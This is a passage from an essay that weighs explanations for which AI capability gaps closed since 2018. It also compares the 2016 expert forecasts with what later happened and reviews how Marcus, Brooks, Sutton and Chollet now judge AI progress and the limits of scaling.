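| The knowledge was written down | Language, which models learned from text | Planning with a model, where MuZero passed the test in 2019 without reading anything |
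| Computers could check the answers | Metareasoning, which improved through practice on checkable problems | Elaboration tolerance, since no program can check whether a cake without eggs will be any good |
| No body was needed | Skilled handling, which does need one and still holds robots back | Continual learning, which needs no body and is still open |
| Agreement attracted money and effort | Transfer, for which Chollet's puzzles had prize competitions | Elaboration tolerance, which closed although hardly anybody was working on it |
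| Vague gaps are easier to call solved | Learning from few examples, where the rating depends on whether earlier training counts | Common sense, which is the vaguest of all but has only the middle rating |

The first explanation fits best. All four gaps with the top rating concern things a model does with text, usually within one conversation or document. The reasoning is slightly circular, because "ordinary use" since 2022 has mostly meant chatbots. It also leaves open how much a machine can learn from text. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that language models support his "bitter lesson" because they improved enormously with more computing power, but also contradict it because they depend on what people have written, and the internet is finite. If he is right, the remaining gaps should increasingly be ones that people have written little about.

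Whether answers can be checked explains more about the years since 2024. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. This matches the middle rating for planning, since agents did far better on METR's self-contained tasks than on assignments inside companies. Sutton gives a more specific reason why mathematics went so well: in a formal proof, as in Go, a program doesn't first have to learn what each step does.

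But GPT-3 could already learn from a few examples in 2020, before developers gave models much practice on checkable problems. The explanation could still fit GPT-3 if we count the next word of a text as a checkable answer, but it would then cover nearly anything with enough data.

Money is harder to credit with closing gaps. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) quotes a newspaper report that billions of dollars were going to startups building humanoid robots, which the startups themselves said were mostly not yet useful in factories or homes. Only the critics of deep learning had named skilled handling of objects as a gap, so this gap attracted a lot of money without wide agreement, and it remains open.

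Vagueness is the most awkward explanation for anyone rating the items. Brooks has a category called "hemming and hawing" for results that look like what people predicted but were achieved differently. His example, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, is Waymo's driverless taxis. They have no driver, but remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dark traffic light, and gig workers come to shut doors that passengers leave open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars met more than 7,000 dark signals and requested human confirmation so often that the requests piled up and stationary cars blocked junctions. Whether such a taxi "drives itself" depends on how much human help the definition allows. The rating for learning from few examples also depends on how the item is defined.

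### An outside check

A survey from before large language models offers another test of whether uncertainty about a task predicted a delay. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine learning researchers how many years it would take before each of 32 narrow tasks had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023) compared the median answers with what AI systems had publicly done by February 2023. He judged that AI systems had done ten of the tasks by then, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

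An unsure person puts the 10% and 90% dates further apart, so the time between the median dates shows how unsure the typical respondent was. It doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed with one another. Fifteen tasks had the same median 50% date, ten years after the survey, which makes them fairly easy to compare.

| Year with a 10% chance | Year with a 90% chance | Done by February 2023 |
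|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 2 of 7 |
| 5 | 20 | 2 of 6 |
| 3 or 4 | 17.5 or 20 | 2 of 2 |

Four of the eight tasks with a wider range arrived early, compared with two of the seven with a narrower range. The whole difference comes from the last row, which contains writing good Python code and answering questions that have no settled answer. The researchers had given those two tasks a chance of arriving early. Uncertainty made almost no difference in the first two rows, which differ only in the later date.

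The kind of task mattered more than whether the lists agreed on it. Eight tasks were forecast to have at least even odds of being feasible by Levermore's cut-off, and four of them were late: winning at *StarCraft*, winning at *Angry Birds*, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, and folding laundry. Five of the six tasks that arrived early involved language or code, such as transcribing speech. Levermore concluded that AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

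This supports the explanation based on written knowledge but counts against the one based on checkable answers, because the score in a game is very easy to check. The evidence against the second explanation may be weaker than it looks, because the survey asked what a well-funded laboratory could do within a year if it chose to, while Levermore counted only what laboratories had shown, and some laboratories may have lost interest in games.

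The researchers also had some idea of which tasks would be achieved sooner. Levermore graded their forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened (1 or 0), so lower is better. The researchers scored 0.21, while always answering "50%" would have scored 0.25. When he shuffled their forecasts among the tasks, the score worsened to 0.31.

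The forecast for generating and proving theorems good enough for top journals has since failed badly. It had the widest range of all, from 10 to 90 years, with a 50% chance only after 50 years. OpenAI reports in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991. Models therefore seem to have managed the proving half of the task about forty years before the forecast's 50% date. But because the task was expected so late, it could also beat its forecast by more years than the other tasks could.

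### What the list authors think now

Marcus has changed his mind least. Belle and Marcus (2026), in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, repeat many of the complaints from his 2018 list. They cite Lake and Baroni's experiments as evidence of the weakness in compositional reasoning, but don't mention that a language model solved that test in 2022.

Belle and Marcus have a better case for their remedy, neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. They count a language model that runs code as an example. By that definition, the systems that wrote the rules of Chollet's games as programs were neuro-symbolic too. Belle and Marcus acknowledge in a footnote that people disagree about whether adding a code interpreter should count the same as adding a logic engine. If it does, Marcus was right about what would help, though he probably didn't expect neural networks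 to write the symbolic part themselves.

Marcus counts sixteen of his seventeen "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct, and he ruled out artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, in 2026 or 2027. However, predictions that something huge won't happen within a year or two are fairly safe.

His bet with Miles Brundage is riskier because it names tasks in advance. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) lists the tasks, which include writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code and converting arbitrary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. OpenAI's models took one day to convert their own proof of the local smoothing conjecture, but one success doesn't show that they can convert arbitrary proofs. In November, Marcus (2026) still called the models unreliable in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, but allowed that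 there was an argument that things were improving. By then he was writing mostly about whether the companies could make money.

Brooks thinks the predictions he made in 2018, with dates attached, held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. In January 2026 he knew of no robot, even in a laboratory, that could get around a cluttered home and deal with a single step. Suction grippers had become much better at picking items from jumbled piles, while robot fingers had improved very slowly. By mid-2026 he no longer expected robots to help old people out of bed or carry parcels through the front door before 2028.

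Brooks's scoring favors him, because most of these predictions take the form "no earlier than" and so count as correct however late the predicted event happens. He now calls his dates for people on Mars "wildly optimistic", but he expects to mark them as not wrong.

Progress has most clearly exceeded his expectations in programming, about which he was especially pessimistic in 2018. ChatGPT once gave him detailed instructions for library functions that didn't exist. In his 2026 scorecard, he acknowledges real progress in coding assistants, though he calls them a narrow use and attributes the progress to the mechanisms that developers build around a model to control what it does.

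Brooks has also moved towards Sutton on one point. He had predicted that conversational agents with long-term memory would be in use by 2025, and he now says they will need a memory for events and probably continuous updating of the model, which is close to continual learning. If the critics wrote their lists today, continual learning would probably get the second strict vote it needed to become an agreed gap, and it would be the only agreed gap still open. Critics can come to agree on a gap because it has proved hard, since it is easier to notice once the others have closed.

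Sutton told an audience at MIT in May 2026 that OaK, his design for an agent that sets its own sub-problems, will need reliable continual learning, and that "we don't have it yet". According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he gave this as the main reason he couldn't show the design working at large scale. Two months later, in a Chinese interview, *重磅｜对话强化学习之父萨顿* (金, 2026), he said he was encouraged by the recent turn to agents but somewhat disappointed by the past eight years, because the industry had concentrated on human data and neglected learning from experience. He has a company to build on this idea, and Brooks has a robotics company, so neither is a neutral judge of what is still missing.

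Chollet proposed in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that we will know AGI has arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. His foundation has kept finding such tasks, but they don't last as long as they used to. The first set of puzzles lasted about five years, the second little more than a year, and the interactive games six months against models with good memory software. Case and Danger describe the planned fourth version as a test of open-ended innovation, which may also be harder to score.

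### Would scaling be enough?

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published the *AAAI 2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, which included a survey with 475 respondents. In the survey, 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

The survey came a few months after a wave of news reports that progress was slowing. Lovely (2026) points out in *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall* that this was the second such wave, after Marcus wrote in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, that deep learning was hitting a wall. Lovely claims only that nobody knows when progress will stop, not that it must continue. METR's time horizons and scores on Chollet's puzzles both kept rising, so respondents who doubted scaling because they thought it had stopped producing gains were wrong about the next eighteen months.

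Their actual answer is harder to judge because it depends on what counts as a current approach. Since the survey, developers have used more computing power, but also trained models far more on tasks with checkable answers, let them run code, and built software that preserves the models' reasoning. Anyone who counts all of this as scaling will think the majority looks increasingly mistaken. Belle and Marcus would say that code interpreters are the kind of addition that scaling was supposed to make unnecessary.

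Continual learning is the majority's best remaining argument. Khurram Javed, Sutton's co-founder, told Sequoia Capital that it is "absolutely an algorithmic gap" and not a matter of data or infrastructure. The argument would fail if a model trained by today's methods learned a new job over several months and kept what it had learned, without anyone retraining it.
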